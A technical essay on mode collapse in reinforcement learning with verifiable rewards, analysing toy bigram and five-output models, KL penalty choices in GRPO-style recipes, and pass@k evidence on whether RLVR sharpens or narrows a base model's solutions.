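
In the five-output example, the trained model could take on any probabilities, which a real network can't do. Dymetman's second example limits which probabilities the trained model can take on, and shows how far the model can then end up from the filtered model under the same objective.

### The experiment

Each output is three tokens long, and each token is 0, 1 or 2, so there are 27 possible outputs. An output passes if its first and last tokens match. Nine outputs pass, including (0,0,0), (0,1,0) and (2,1,2). The reference model's probabilities for each token depend on all the earlier tokens. These probabilities are random and mildly uneven, and the model passes about 35% of the time.

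The model being trained is a bigram model, which chooses each token based only on the one before it. The verifier checks only whether the last token matches the first, but the model has no access to the first token when it chooses the last. Dymetman computed the objective and its gradient exactly over all 27 outputs, so there was no sampling noise, and ran 8,000 steps of gradient ascent at each of several values of $\beta$.

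| $1/\beta$ | Entropy | Most likely outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.52 | (0,0,0) at 37%, with about 19 outputs in play |
| 5 | 1.10 | (0,0,0) at 63%, (1,1,1) at 20%, (2,2,2) at 14% |
| 10 | 0.22 | (0,0,0) at 97%, (0,2,0) at 1.7%, (0,1,0) at 0.5% |
| 20 | 0.06 | (0,0,0) at 99.3% |
| 100 | 0.04 | (0,0,0) at 99.6% |
| Filtered model | about 2.0 | all nine passing outputs |

At $1/\beta = 5$, the three outputs that a bigram model can produce by copying the previous token have 97% of the probability. The other six passing outputs have almost none, compared with about 49% in the filtered model. At $1/\beta = 10$, a single output has 97%.

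The total variation distance to the filtered model ends near 0.67. Dymetman searched the bigram family for the closest model by that measure, using 200 random starts, and found one at about 0.37, though he doesn't claim it is the true minimum. During the sweep, the distance falls at first because probability is leaving the failures, then rises once the passing outputs start to disappear. The forward KL from the filtered model rises throughout, to about 6.3, while the best bigram model by that measure has about 1.0.

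He repeated the experiment with eight random reference models and got the same pattern. At $1/\beta = 50$, the average success rate was 0.996 and the average distance was 0.70. Average entropy was 0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.27, so some runs probably kept a second output.

### Why success outweighs closeness

Take two models $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with success rates $\mu$ and $\mu'$. The difference between their scores is

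$$J(\pi') - J(\pi) = (\mu' - \mu) - \beta\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi' \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) - \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})\big].$$

Shrinking $\beta$ shrinks the second part and leaves the first alone, so any advantage in success rate eventually outweighs any difference in divergence.

For example, the bigram model with the lowest forward KL passes only 39% of the time, so it can't score above 0.39 at any $\beta$. A model that always writes (0,0,0) scores about $1 - 2.16\beta$, which is higher whenever $\beta$ is below 0.28. The 2.16 is this model's divergence from the reference model. The distance of 0.67 implies that the filtered model gives (0,0,0) a probability of about one third, so the reference model gives it about 0.115, and the divergence is $-\ln 0.115 \approx 2.16$.

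The filtered model would beat both, but a bigram model can't represent it. Once the middle token is fixed, a bigram model's first and last tokens are independent. If the first token is then equally likely to be 0, 1 or 2, the last token will match it a third of the time, whatever distribution the model gives the last token. The model can pass every time only if the middle token determines both of its neighbours, so it can produce at most three different outputs, one for each middle token.

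Repeating one answer is much easier for a token-by-token model than matching the filtered model. It only has to give one token a high probability at each position, which even the crudest such model can do. Matching the filtered model also requires getting the proportions right wherever answers branch. Dymetman cites proofs that, for some reference models and quite simple verifiers, no token-by-token model can do this. Researchers suspect the same is true for a verifier that only checks whether a particular word appears.

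Statisticians call a family of models misspecified when it doesn't contain the target. Dymetman calls the resulting shortfall the misspecification gap, which would remain even with a perfect optimiser. The second shortfall, which he calls the optimisation gap, arises when gradient methods don't find the best model in the family.

He describes the collapsed policy as dramatically worse than what the family can do. That is true of its closeness to the filtered model, but a bigram model can't produce all nine passing outputs and also pass every time. The bigram model with the lowest forward KL is barely more accurate than the reference. The one at distance 0.37 could fail up to 37% of the time, since the filtered model never fails.

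### From nine outputs to three, and from three to one

Dymetman's main explanation is the misspecification gap. His own numbers suggest that it accounts for only part of the collapse.

A bigram model can always pass while dividing its probability among the outputs (0,0,0), (1,1,1) and (2,2,2) in any proportions. It can therefore come arbitrarily close to the reference model conditioned on producing one of them. The scores below follow from his reported figures at $\beta = 0.1$.

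| Model | Available to a bigram model? | KL from reference | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered model, nine outputs | no | 1.05 | 0.90 |
| Reference conditioned on the three repeats | yes, as a limit | 1.72 | 0.83 |
| (0,0,0) every time | yes, as a limit | 2.16 | 0.78 |

The model with three outputs outscores the model with one at every positive $\beta$, because both always pass and the first is closer to the reference. The trained model at $1/\beta = 5$ closely resembles the three-output model, and (0,0,0) has about 65% of the probability on the three repeats, the same share as in the reference. So the drop from nine outputs to three comes from the limits of the model, which is doing about as well as it can. The further drop to one output at $1/\beta = 10$ happens because gradient ascent failed to find a better model that was available in the same family.

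A better solution was also close by. A bigram model that always starts and ends with 0 passes whatever the middle token is, and spreading its probability over (0,0,0), (0,1,0) and (0,2,0) is already better than always writing (0,0,0).

Dymetman briefly reports direct evidence for the second cause. He replaced the bigram model with one that conditions on both earlier tokens and can therefore represent the filtered model. Exact gradient training from the reference model still collapsed at small $\beta$. He attributes this to the steep gain in success rate early in training, which pushes the model towards a single output before it gets near the target. Starting from a solution already trained at a moderate $\beta$ substantially reduced the collapse, so the result depends on where training starts.

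A simpler model shows how this can happen. Suppose the model stores one adjustable score, or logit, for each output and turns the logits into probabilities in the usual way. With the penalty negligible, the gradient of the success rate with respect to the logit of output $y$ is

$$\frac{\partial \mu}{\partial z_y} = \pi(y)\,\big(v(y) - \mu\big).$$

In the earlier five-output model, output 2 starts at 0.22 and output 1 at 0.10, and both pass. Their gradients are 0.11 and 0.05, so the first step increases the odds of output 2 against output 1, although the optimum would leave those odds unchanged. The next step starts from a larger gap. The KL penalty counteracts this, but its effect on each logit is proportional to $\beta$ and to the output's current probability, so it is weakest for outputs whose probability is already near zero. This argument does not require the model to be too small.

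### The target or the divergence

Many researchers blame collapse on reverse KL, which is often described as "mode-seeking" because it gives little penalty for missing parts of the target. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) argues that the common RLVR methods all minimise reverse KL and are therefore susceptible to collapse. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) propose alternatives to reverse KL as a remedy for falling pass@k.

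GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues disagree in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2025). They point out that the mode-seeking picture comes from fitting something simple, such as a single bell curve, to a distribution with two humps. Reverse KL puts the curve over one hump, while forward KL stretches it across both. If the model is flexible enough to fit both humps, both divergences are zero when it matches the target. They think large language models are closer to the flexible case, and that we should therefore examine the target itself.

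GX-Chen and colleagues object that the pass-or-fail optimum keeps the reference model's odds among passing outputs, so a correct answer that starts out 99 times rarer than another stays 99 times rarer. They count this as collapse because they call a solution diverse only if it gives every high-reward output a high probability. The conference abstract of *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* goes further and says the objective induces collapse "regardless of the policy optimization algorithm used".

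That complaint differs from Dymetman's. He measures what training lost relative to the filtered model, while they measure how far the result is from an even spread. By their standard, the filtered model itself can count as collapsed. A lopsided reference model explains why a rare correct answer stays rare after training, but not why an answer with a fifth of the passing probability should disappear.

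Part of the dispute is also about two different uses of forward KL. One can replace the usual penalty with $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$. GX-Chen and colleagues show that the optimum is then

$$\pi(y) = \frac{\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\Lambda - r(y)},$$

where the constant $\Lambda$ makes the probabilities sum to one. All passing outputs still share one multiplier, so their odds don't change. In the five-output model at $\beta = 0.1$, this optimum passes about 95% of the time instead of 99.995%, with the same mix of passes. Reversing the penalty therefore does nothing for diversity at the optimum. But Dymetman recommends something else, which is to minimise the forward KL from the filtered model to the trained one, as rejection fine-tuning does. On a model as restricted as the bigram model, where GX-Chen and colleagues accept that the mode-seeking picture applies, the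 direction of that divergence decides what the model gives up: variety under reverse KL, accuracy under forward KL.

Their experiment on a real language model is harder to interpret than they suggest. They asked Qwen2.5-3B, a model with about three billion parameters, to pick 1 or 2 uniformly at random, and gave a reward of 1 for either number in the right format. With the ordinary penalty, across a range of $\beta$ values and random seeds, all but one run ended up giving only one of the two answers. In most runs that answer was 1, which was already the starting model's more likely answer.

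The exact optimum would have kept the starting odds between 1 and 2. GX-Chen and colleagues don't report those odds in their account of the result, so we can't tell how much of the collapse the optimum itself would have produced. If most but not all of the collapsed runs settled on 1, some settled on 2. Their theorem shows that the optimum never favours the less likely of two answers with equal rewards, so those runs, at least, must have failed to reach it.

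They also tested a remedy called Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA). It picks a likely passing output as an anchor and gives each other passing output a bonus of $\beta$ times the log of the ratio of the anchor's reference probability to its own. In the five-output model at $\beta = 0.1$, output 1 would get a bonus of 0.079 relative to output 2. The new optimum gives all passing outputs the same probability, so it is no longer the filtered model. With MARA, many of the Qwen runs learned to give 1 and 2 almost equally often. This is good evidence that changing the reward can prevent collapse, but it doesn't show what causes the collapse, because the bonus both changes the target and gives rarer answers a larger push at every step, which would also counteract the early advantage of common answers.

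*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers a third explanation, attributing the collapse to the maximisation of average reward. On this account, the KL penalty only opposes the pressure to collapse, and needs careful tuning to do so. The proposed fix divides each reward by the probability of the outcome, which removes the advantage that likely outputs have in the gradient above. This explanation fits the drop from three outputs to one better than the other two do, because the target and the family in that example both allowed more variety than training kept.

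### How much 27 outputs can tell us

The identity behind the bigram result holds for a model of any size, and at any size, knowing the exact optimum isn't enough to predict where gradient training will stop. The numbers are specific to the bigram model. A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, can look back at every earlier token in its context, so it doesn't have the bigram model's particular handicap. It may still be unable to match the filtered model on hard reasoning problems, but this example doesn't show how large that gap would be.

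The bigram model also can't reproduce its reference model, which uses both earlier tokens, whereas a network in ordinary training starts as a copy of its reference. Dymetman followed exact gradients for thousands of steps, but real training uses noisy estimates from samples and may stop long before it settles. Noise could eliminate rare answers that happened not to appear in a batch, while stopping early could preserve some of them. For these reasons, $1/\beta = 10$ is not a reliable threshold for collapse in a large model.

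The two gaps suggest different experiments. If the same network can learn the filtered distribution from a large set of passing samples but loses it under reinforcement learning, its capacity isn't the problem. If starting from a model trained at a larger $\beta$ preserves more of the passing outputs, as it did in Dymetman's small example, the optimiser's path is at least partly responsible for the collapse.

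Dymetman offers his account to explain why a trained model's pass@k sometimes falls below the reference model's. In his example, though, pass@k rises at every $k$, because the collapsed model passes far more often than the reference model, even though it gives only one answer. Pass@k can fall only if the success rate falls on some problem. This could happen if a pattern that training strengthened on one problem gives the wrong answer on another, but an example with only one prompt can't show this.

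## Training recipes that drop the KL penalty

As a positive $\beta$ shrinks toward zero, the unique optimum approaches the filtered model. At $\beta = 0$ the optimum is no longer unique, because every model that always passes gets the same score. Many of the best-known open RLVR recipes set $\beta$ to zero, so which of these models they approach depends on the training algorithm.

### Who dropped it, and why

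*100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) surveys the open projects that tried to reproduce DeepSeek R1 in the months after its release. Among the projects for which it records whether a KL penalty was used, most left it out.

| Recipe | Starting model | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | Qwen2.5-32B, pretrained only | omitted |
| DAPO | Qwen2.5-32B, pretrained only | omitted |
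| SRPO | Qwen2.5-32B, pretrained only | omitted |
| Dr. GRPO | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, pretrained only | omitted |
| MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | MiMo-7B, pretrained only | omitted |
| Skywork-OR1 | Qwen models fine-tuned on DeepSeek R1's outputs | omitted |
| Light-R1 | a Qwen model fine-tuned on DeepSeek R1's outputs | kept |
| Logic-RL | a 7B model | kept |

Both groups reported large gains, but the recipes differ in so many other ways that their benchmark scores don't isolate the effect of the penalty.

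The developers gave different reasons for dropping the penalty. Open-Reasoner-Zero's team ran ablations and found that it wasn't needed at scale and held back the growth of response length. DAPO's team argued that a model learning to write long chains of reasoning will end up far from its starting point anyway, so there is little sense in trying to keep it close. For Dr. GRPO, Liu and colleagues pointed out that a rule-based verifier, unlike a learned reward model, doesn't become unreliable when the outputs drift. Mistral reported that, for its Magistral models, the penalty required keeping a second copy of the model in memory and running it on every output, yet the policy still drifted a long way.

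Ziegler and colleagues added the penalty in 2019 because they worried that the model would drift toward outputs for which the reward network's scores were meaningless. Liu and colleagues' argument resolves that worry, but it doesn't address the penalty's other role of selecting among models that all pass. The finding about length fits the theory quite well. At the exact optimum, the passing outputs to a prompt have the same mix of lengths as the reference model's passing outputs, so average length can rise only if the reference model's passing outputs were longer on average than its failing ones. Any further growth must come from something other than conditioning, and a penalty should counteract it.

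Skywork-OR1 tested the penalty on a 7B model. With the penalty, the KL divergence soon fell towards zero and the score on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, stopped improving. The paper concluded that the penalty kept the model too close to its reference. The stalled score suggests that something was wrong, but the low divergence is weaker evidence than it looks, because GRPO averages the penalty over tokens. For a prompt with a 50% success rate, full conditioning on success produces a total divergence of 0.69 nats, which is only 0.00007 per token for a 10,000-token solution.

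Some options also fall between keeping and dropping the penalty. Kimi k1.5 penalises distance from the model that produced the latest batch of samples instead of from a fixed reference. Like resetting the reference model, this limits each step but not the total distance travelled.

### What happens when researchers remove it

Four papers compare the same training method with and without the penalty. Han, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Aligned Reward*, trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics. Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Group Pattern Selection Optimization*, trained two reasoning models with a GRPO variant called GPSO. *Reinforcement Learning for Out-of-Distribution Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), by researchers at the Mayo Clinic and the University of Illinois, is about assigning billing codes to hospital stays. Kaddour (2026), in *Target Policy Optimization*,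 trained small transformers on toy tasks where passes are rare.

| Experiment | Measure | With KL | Without KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues, GRPO | average of five mathematics benchmarks | 53.4% | 54.0% |
| Han and colleagues, GRPO with their added reward | same | 54.1% | 53.3% |
| Wang and colleagues, 1.5B model | average of AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and GPQA | 43.9% | 46.3% |
| Wang and colleagues, 7B model | same | 45.2% | 47.1% |
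| Hospital billing codes | pass@1 | 38.5% | 39.8% |
| Hospital billing codes | pass@8 | 48.2% | 42.4% |
| Kaddour, reversing 7 tokens | success rate | 85.5% | 33.4% |
| Kaddour, reversing 8 tokens | success rate | 72.4% | 7.5% |

The differences in Han and colleagues' experiment are too small to mean much. The limited number of test problems alone gives each average a standard error of about 0.4 points, and variation between training runs adds to the uncertainty. The direction of the difference also reverses when they add their second reward, which favours answers that depend closely on the question. They used $\beta = 0.001$, so in theory they were comparing a negligible penalty with none.

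Wang and colleagues found larger gains and say the penalty consistently hurts because it stops the model from exploring. I put less weight on this than they do.

Each AIME score comes from 30 problems with four attempts apiece, so the 1.5B model's gain on AIME 2024, from 54.2% to 58.3%, amounts to five more passes in 120 attempts. Another result suggests how noisy the scores are. With the penalty on, the 7B model scored 1.3 points higher without pattern selection, the component that gives GPSO its name and is meant to raise scores. A gain of about two points is not much larger than this difference.

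In the billing-code experiments, removing the penalty often made training collapse. The runs that finished had a slightly better pass@1 but a much worse pass@8, so a researcher who looked only at pass@1 would have concluded that dropping the penalty was a small improvement. Pass@8 was 9.7 percentage points higher than pass@1 with the penalty but only 2.6 points higher without it, so the model trained without it was giving nearly the same answer every time. Gradually removing the penalty during training reduced the variety of answers just as much (pass@8 was 42.0%) and didn't improve pass@1. The reward gave partial credit for partly correct codes and the test cases were new to the model, so the exact result for pass-or-fail rewards doesn't apply directly.

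The same paper suggests why the penalty might hold a model back late in training. Once most groups of outputs either all pass or all fail, the reward contributes nothing to the updates from those groups, while the penalty still pulls the model towards the reference model. The occasional mixed group pushes the other way, and at the optimum the two effects cancel on average, but the uneven timing causes trouble in practice because the penalty acts steadily and the reward only in bursts.

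Kaddour found by far the largest effect. His network had to reverse a string of zeros and ones and earned a reward only if the whole string was right. Random guessing correctly reverses a seven-token string once in 128 attempts, so at first about 94% of groups of eight contain no pass. GRPO without the penalty learned the task poorly at seven tokens and hardly at all at nine or ten, where GRPO with the penalty still succeeded 70% and 50% of the time. Each string has only one correct reversal, so the penalty could not have helped by determining the choice between passing outputs, as it does in the theorem. Its benefit must have come from stabilising the optimiser, which a pretrained model that already passes fairly often may not need.

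### Natural-gradient training follows the tilted family

Without the KL penalty, the outcome depends on the path training takes. The five-output model is small enough to work this out exactly. Its reference probabilities are 0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25 and 0.25, and the first three outputs pass.

Give each output $y$ its own logit $z_y$, and let $\mu$ be the current success rate. An ordinary gradient step treats equal changes in the logits as equally large. The natural gradient instead measures the size of a step by how much it changes the output distribution, using KL divergence. For this model, following it in very small steps gives

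$$\frac{dz_y}{dt} = v(y) - \mu.$$

Every passing logit rises at the rate $1-\mu$ and every failing logit falls at the rate $\mu$. The odds between two passing outputs therefore never change, and the log-odds of passing against failing grow at a rate of exactly 1. After training for a time $t$, the odds of passing are $e^t$ times what they were at the start:

$$\frac{\mu_t}{1-\mu_t} = e^{t}\,\frac{s}{1-s}.$$

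This is the tilted distribution with $\beta = 1/t$. Stopping at $t = 1$ gives the optimum for $\beta = 1$, which has a success rate of 73%. Stopping at $t = 5$ gives the optimum for $\beta = 0.2$, which has a success rate of 99.3%. So a recipe with no penalty can still approach the filtered model, and training longer has the same effect as lowering $\beta$.

Kaddour's method, in an idealised form, comes close to this. For each group of outputs, it multiplies the current probabilities by the exponential of the standardised rewards to get a target, then fits the network to that target. He shows that the target is the best trade-off between reward and KL divergence from the current model. Applied to all five outputs with a perfect fit, the method raises the success rate from 50% to 88% after one round and 99.4% after two, and the mix of passing outputs stays the same. When he removed the current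 probabilities from the target, performance got worse at every length he tested.

### Ordinary gradient ascent favours common answers

On the same logits, ordinary gradient ascent multiplies the natural-gradient rate by $\pi(y)$, the factor that helps explain the three-token model's collapse. For two passing outputs $a$ and $b$,

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi(b)} = (1-\mu)\,\big(\pi(a)-\pi(b)\big).$$

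The commoner one gains on the other for as long as any failures remain, and its lead grows faster as the gap widens.

The equations have an exact solution. The table compares the two paths at equal success rates.

| Success rate | Method | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Reference | 0.100 | 0.220 | 0.180 | 0 |
| 90% | Natural gradient | 0.180 | 0.396 | 0.324 | 0.37 |
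| 90% | Ordinary gradient | 0.101 | 0.509 | 0.291 | 0.41 |
| 99% | Natural gradient | 0.198 | 0.436 | 0.356 | 0.64 |
| 99% | Ordinary gradient | 0.038 | 0.781 | 0.170 | 0.90 |
| 99.9% | Natural gradient | 0.200 | 0.440 | 0.360 | 0.69 |
| 99.9% | Ordinary gradient | 0.010 | 0.938 | 0.051 | 1.27 |

When the success rate reaches 99%, ordinary gradient ascent has made output 1 less likely than before training, even though output 1 always passes. With unlimited training time, output 2 takes all the probability, because $e^{-z_y}$ falls at the same rate for every passing output. If we set the starting logits to the logs of the probabilities, $e^{-z_y}$ starts at 10 for output 1, 4.5 for output 2 and 5.6 for output 3. It reaches zero first for output 2, so that output's logit goes to infinity while the other two stay finite.

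This example has no sampling noise, no limit on what the model can represent and no verifier error, so removing the penalty and using the ordinary gradient is enough to cause collapse. Stopping early helps. When the pass rate reaches 90%, output 1 still has 11% of the passing probability, compared with 20% in the filtered model. But after the start, ordinary gradient ascent never matches a member of the tilted family.

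A language model's outputs share tokens and weights instead of each having its own logit, so strengthening one solution can also strengthen a rarer one that resembles it. Most training runs use optimisers such as Adam, which rescale each weight's gradient by its recent size and don't follow the natural gradient either. The table shows a tendency to look for in real runs, but not how strong it will be.

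GRPO's clipping rule limits how fast a model drifts from the original but not how far, although it is sometimes thought of as a substitute for the KL penalty. The rule removes the incentive to raise a token's probability by more than a set fraction, often 20%, above its value in the model that produced the samples. Each new batch comes from the updated model, so the limit resets, and twenty rounds of 20% growth multiply a probability by 38. A limit on ratios suits conditioning, which multiplies the probabilities of all passing outputs by the same number. DAPO raises the upper limit to give rare tokens more room to grow, a change meant to counter the loss of variety in GRPO.

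### Whether on-policy training stays near its starting point

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, argue that reinforcement learning is inherently biased toward solutions near the starting model, even without a KL penalty. In their experiments, models trained on a new task by reinforcement learning lost less of their earlier abilities than models trained to similar performance by supervised fine-tuning. How much a model forgot was closely related to its KL divergence from the starting model, measured on the new task.

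Their explanation splits training into two alternating steps. In the first, the model samples outputs and keeps those that pass. Of all the distributions that always pass, the kept outputs follow the one closest to the current model. In the second, the network moves to the closest distribution it can represent. Under suitable conditions on the family of distributions, repeating these steps leads to the representable solution with the smallest KL divergence from the starting model. In the five-output model, one exact round is enough, because the passing samples already follow the filtered model.

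The ordinary gradient path above doesn't carry out those steps exactly, and it ends at a model that always gives output 2. That model's divergence from the reference is 1.51, more than twice the 0.69 of the filtered model, which is the nearest solution. It is still the nearest of the models that always give the same passing answer. Supervised fine-tuning on a teacher that always gives output 1 would end at 2.30. The example therefore supports a weaker version of the claim, that a model trained on its own samples tends to settle on answers that were already likely, while training on a teacher's answers can move it anywhere. This may well explain why a model trained on its own samples forgets less, but it can stay close to the starting model in this sense and still lose most of the ways to pass.

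### How GRPO changes the penalty when it is kept

Recipes that keep the penalty don't necessarily apply the $\beta$ that they state. GRPO divides each reward by the standard deviation of its group, which for a pass-or-fail reward in a large group is $\sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)}$. Dividing the reward by this number has the same effect on the optimum as multiplying $\beta$ by it:

$$\beta_{\text{eff}} = \beta\sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)}.$$

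With $\beta = 0.1$, its effective value is 0.05 on a prompt with a 50% success rate and 0.003 on a prompt with a 0.1% success rate. The penalty is weakest on very hard and very easy prompts.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) treats GRPO as a series of rounds, each of which uses the standard deviation from the previous round. Every round's optimum is again a tilted distribution, so the odds among passing outputs don't change. The success rate follows a recurrence, and Mroueh showed that if it converges to a fixed point, that point is above the reference model's success rate.

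Successive rounds can keep raising the pass rate. In the five-output model at $\beta = 1$, the exact optimum without the division passes 73% of the time. With the division, the first round reaches 88%. This makes the standard deviation smaller, which weakens the penalty, and the next three rounds reach 96%, 99.3% and 99.999%. Implementations add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. This eventually stops the increase, but only when failures are extremely rare.

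Real groups are small, which makes the effect much milder. In a group where a share $m$ of the outputs pass, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{m(1-m)}$, and it is zero when they all agree. Averaging over random groups, the division multiplies the push from the reward by

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\sqrt{m(1-m)}\big]}{\mu(1-\mu)}.$$

| Success rate | Multiplier, very large groups | Multiplier, groups of eight |
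|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| 0.1 | 3.3 | 2.3 |
| 0.001 | 32 | 2.6 |

On the hardest prompts, nearly all groups of eight contain no pass and contribute nothing to the gradient, which offsets most of the extra weight on the few that do. At $\beta = 1$, the five-output model would now settle at a success rate of about 91%. With groups of eight, dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards therefore acts roughly like making $\beta$ two to three times smaller on every prompt. Dr. GRPO removes this division and also GRPO's division by output length, which, as Zhang and colleagues explain, favours short correct answers over long ones and so changes the relative odds of passing outputs.

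The direction of the penalty can also differ from what the formula suggests. GRPO estimates the KL divergence from sampled tokens, and the gradient printed in *Reinforcement Learning for Out-of-Distribution Reasoning in LLMs* gives each sampled token a weight of $\beta(\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_\theta - 1)$. For an output of one token, the average over the model's samples is

$$\beta\sum_y \big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)-\pi_\theta(y)\big)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y) = -\beta\,\nabla_\theta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta).$$

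This is the gradient of the forward KL, although the estimate is of the reverse KL. The optimum is then the one GX-Chen and colleagues derived for a forward-KL penalty. It keeps the odds among passing outputs but fails more often. For longer outputs, the trained model generates the earlier tokens, so the penalty doesn't exactly match either direction of the KL.

The difference matters for rare answers. Under reverse KL, the penalty's pull on an output's logit fades as the output's probability approaches zero. Under forward KL, the pull approaches $\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$, so on average the penalty still pushes up the probability of an answer that training has nearly eliminated. That average depends on occasionally sampling the rare answer and giving it a very large weight. If the answer never appears in a batch, the penalty can't directly raise its probability.

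## Pass@k before and after training in mathematics and code

Exact conditioning never lowers pass@k on training problems. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that real RLVR models often do worse than their base models when both get enough attempts. This started a dispute about whether RLVR teaches a model anything new. The dispute mixes two claims. One is that training sharpens the model, making the base model's own solutions more likely without adding new ones. The other is that training narrows the model, so that it can no longer solve some problems the base model could. Conditioning predicts sharpening and, on training problems, rules out narrowing.

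### The crossing curves

For mathematics, Yue and colleagues mostly used models from SimpleRL-Zoo, an open project that trained Llama-3.1-8B and three sizes of Qwen2.5 (7, 14 and 32 billion parameters). The project ran GRPO on the training problems of GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and MATH (competition problems), and rewarded only correct answers. Yue and colleagues gave each base model and its trained version the same prompts, with no worked examples. They sampled at a temperature of 0.6, which makes likely tokens more likely, and a top-p of 0.95, which excludes the least likely tokens at each step. They drew 128 or 1,024 samples per problem, depending on the benchmark, each up to 16,384 tokens long.

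The trained models scored higher with one attempt, but the base models overtook them somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of mathematics and science questions, the 32B base model led by about 9 points at $k=128$. Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B, known for strong scores on AIME 2024, started nearly 30 points ahead of their base models on that benchmark but also fell behind with more attempts. Two models trained on programming problems and a vision-language model trained on geometry showed the same pattern, although the programming models were trained from fine-tuned models instead of purely pretrained ones.

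On AIME 2024, the 7B base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and the trained model solved 19, all among those 23. In a block of about 50 problems from LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the starting model had missed. On Minerva, training moved many problems from low success rates to nearly 100%, as conditioning would. However, it also increased the number of problems with no passes, which conditioning would not do.

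These are all test problems, so the guarantee about pass@k does not cover them. To test it, we need pass@k on the training problems.

### One run measured on its own training problems

Yue and colleagues measured this for one run. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad-level mathematics, and held out another 821 for testing. They used groups of eight outputs and no KL penalty.

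| GRPO steps | Training pass@1 | Training pass@256 | Test pass@1 | Test pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Training pass@1 rose from 9.9% in the base model to 26.1% at step 150 and 42.5% at step 450. When the paper describes the rise, it gives only the last two figures.

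The filtered model would have a training pass@1 of at least 67.2%, because it always passes any problem that the base model can solve. By step 450, training had raised pass@1 57% of the way from 9.9% to that figure, so the model had moved toward the optimum but was still far from it.

Pass@256 on the training problems fell by 2.9 points, a net loss of 58 problems. Sampling noise is an unlikely explanation, since even if 400 problems had switched between solved and unsolved by chance, the net change would have a standard deviation of only 20. The missing penalty doesn't explain the loss either, because all of the many optimal models at $\beta = 0$ pass every training problem that can be passed.

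Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, also concludes that the exact optimum cannot explain the loss of coverage and attributes it to finite sampling. If the model solves a problem once in 100 attempts, 92% of groups of eight contain no pass and so give no signal. Meanwhile, updates from other problems keep changing the shared weights, and the model may lose the rare solution before the algorithm has reinforced it often enough. This explanation is plausible and fits the table, where pass@1 rises quickly while coverage declines slowly.

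Later in training, between steps 150 and 450, pass@1 rose by 16.4 points on the training problems but only 3.2 points on the test problems, while pass@256 on the test problems fell by 4.4 points.

### Whether the base model already had the reasoning

To test for sharpening, Yue and colleagues sampled 16 responses from the 7B base model and 16 from its trained version for each of two AIME problems, then computed the base model's perplexity on all of them. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so it is low when the model assigns the text high probability. The perplexities of the trained model's responses fell in the lower part of the range for the base model's own responses.

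The trained model was therefore writing text typical of the base model. Yue and colleagues go further and conclude that all the reasoning paths the trained models use are already present in the base models. Results from two problems are weak evidence for that. Perplexity is also an average per token, so a solution could contain one unlikely but crucial step and still have low perplexity. Even at a perplexity of 1.2, a 1,000-token response has a total probability of about $e^{-182}$.

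Conditioning more specifically predicts that the trained model's passing responses should have the same perplexities as the base model's passing responses. Yue and colleagues instead compared the trained model's passing responses with all of the base model's responses, including failures. The trained model's lower perplexities might mean that passing responses are more predictable than failing ones, in which case conditioning would also lower perplexity. They could also mean that training favoured common passing responses over rare ones, as ordinary gradient ascent does.

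Yue and colleagues also compared RLVR with distillation, in which a model trains on text written by a stronger one. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which was trained on DeepSeek R1's outputs, beat its base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, at every $k$ they tested. They conclude that distillation adds new reasoning patterns and RLVR doesn't. Distillation can add them, because its target is the teacher's distribution, which need not resemble the base model's. But the pass@k curve can't prove that it did, because a solution that the base model could already produce, but too rarely to appear in its samples, would look just as new.

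### Six algorithms and a small KL penalty

In the same Omni-MATH set-up, Yue and colleagues compared GRPO with PPO, RLOO, ReMax, Reinforce++ and DAPO, all without a KL penalty. The six algorithms differ mainly in how they compute the baseline and which samples they keep. On the test set, their pass@1 ranged from 23.8% to 28.1% and their pass@256 from 67.0% to 69.7%. The base model's pass@256 was 69.1%.

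There was little narrowing at this stage of training (step 150 for GRPO). Three of the six algorithms slightly exceeded the base model's test pass@256, and all six did on MATH500, a set of 500 test problems from MATH. Pass@1 on the Omni-MATH test problems had more than doubled under every algorithm. The comparison is therefore much stronger evidence of sharpening than of narrowing.

Yue and colleagues summarise each algorithm by its "sampling efficiency gap", the base model's pass@256 minus the trained model's pass@1. They treat the base model's pass@256 as a stand-in for the best RLVR could achieve. On training problems, the gap estimates how far the trained model is from the filtered model's success rate. On test problems, they report gaps between 42.6 and 43.9 points in the text, but the scores they list imply a range from 41.0 for RLOO to 45.3 for ReMax.

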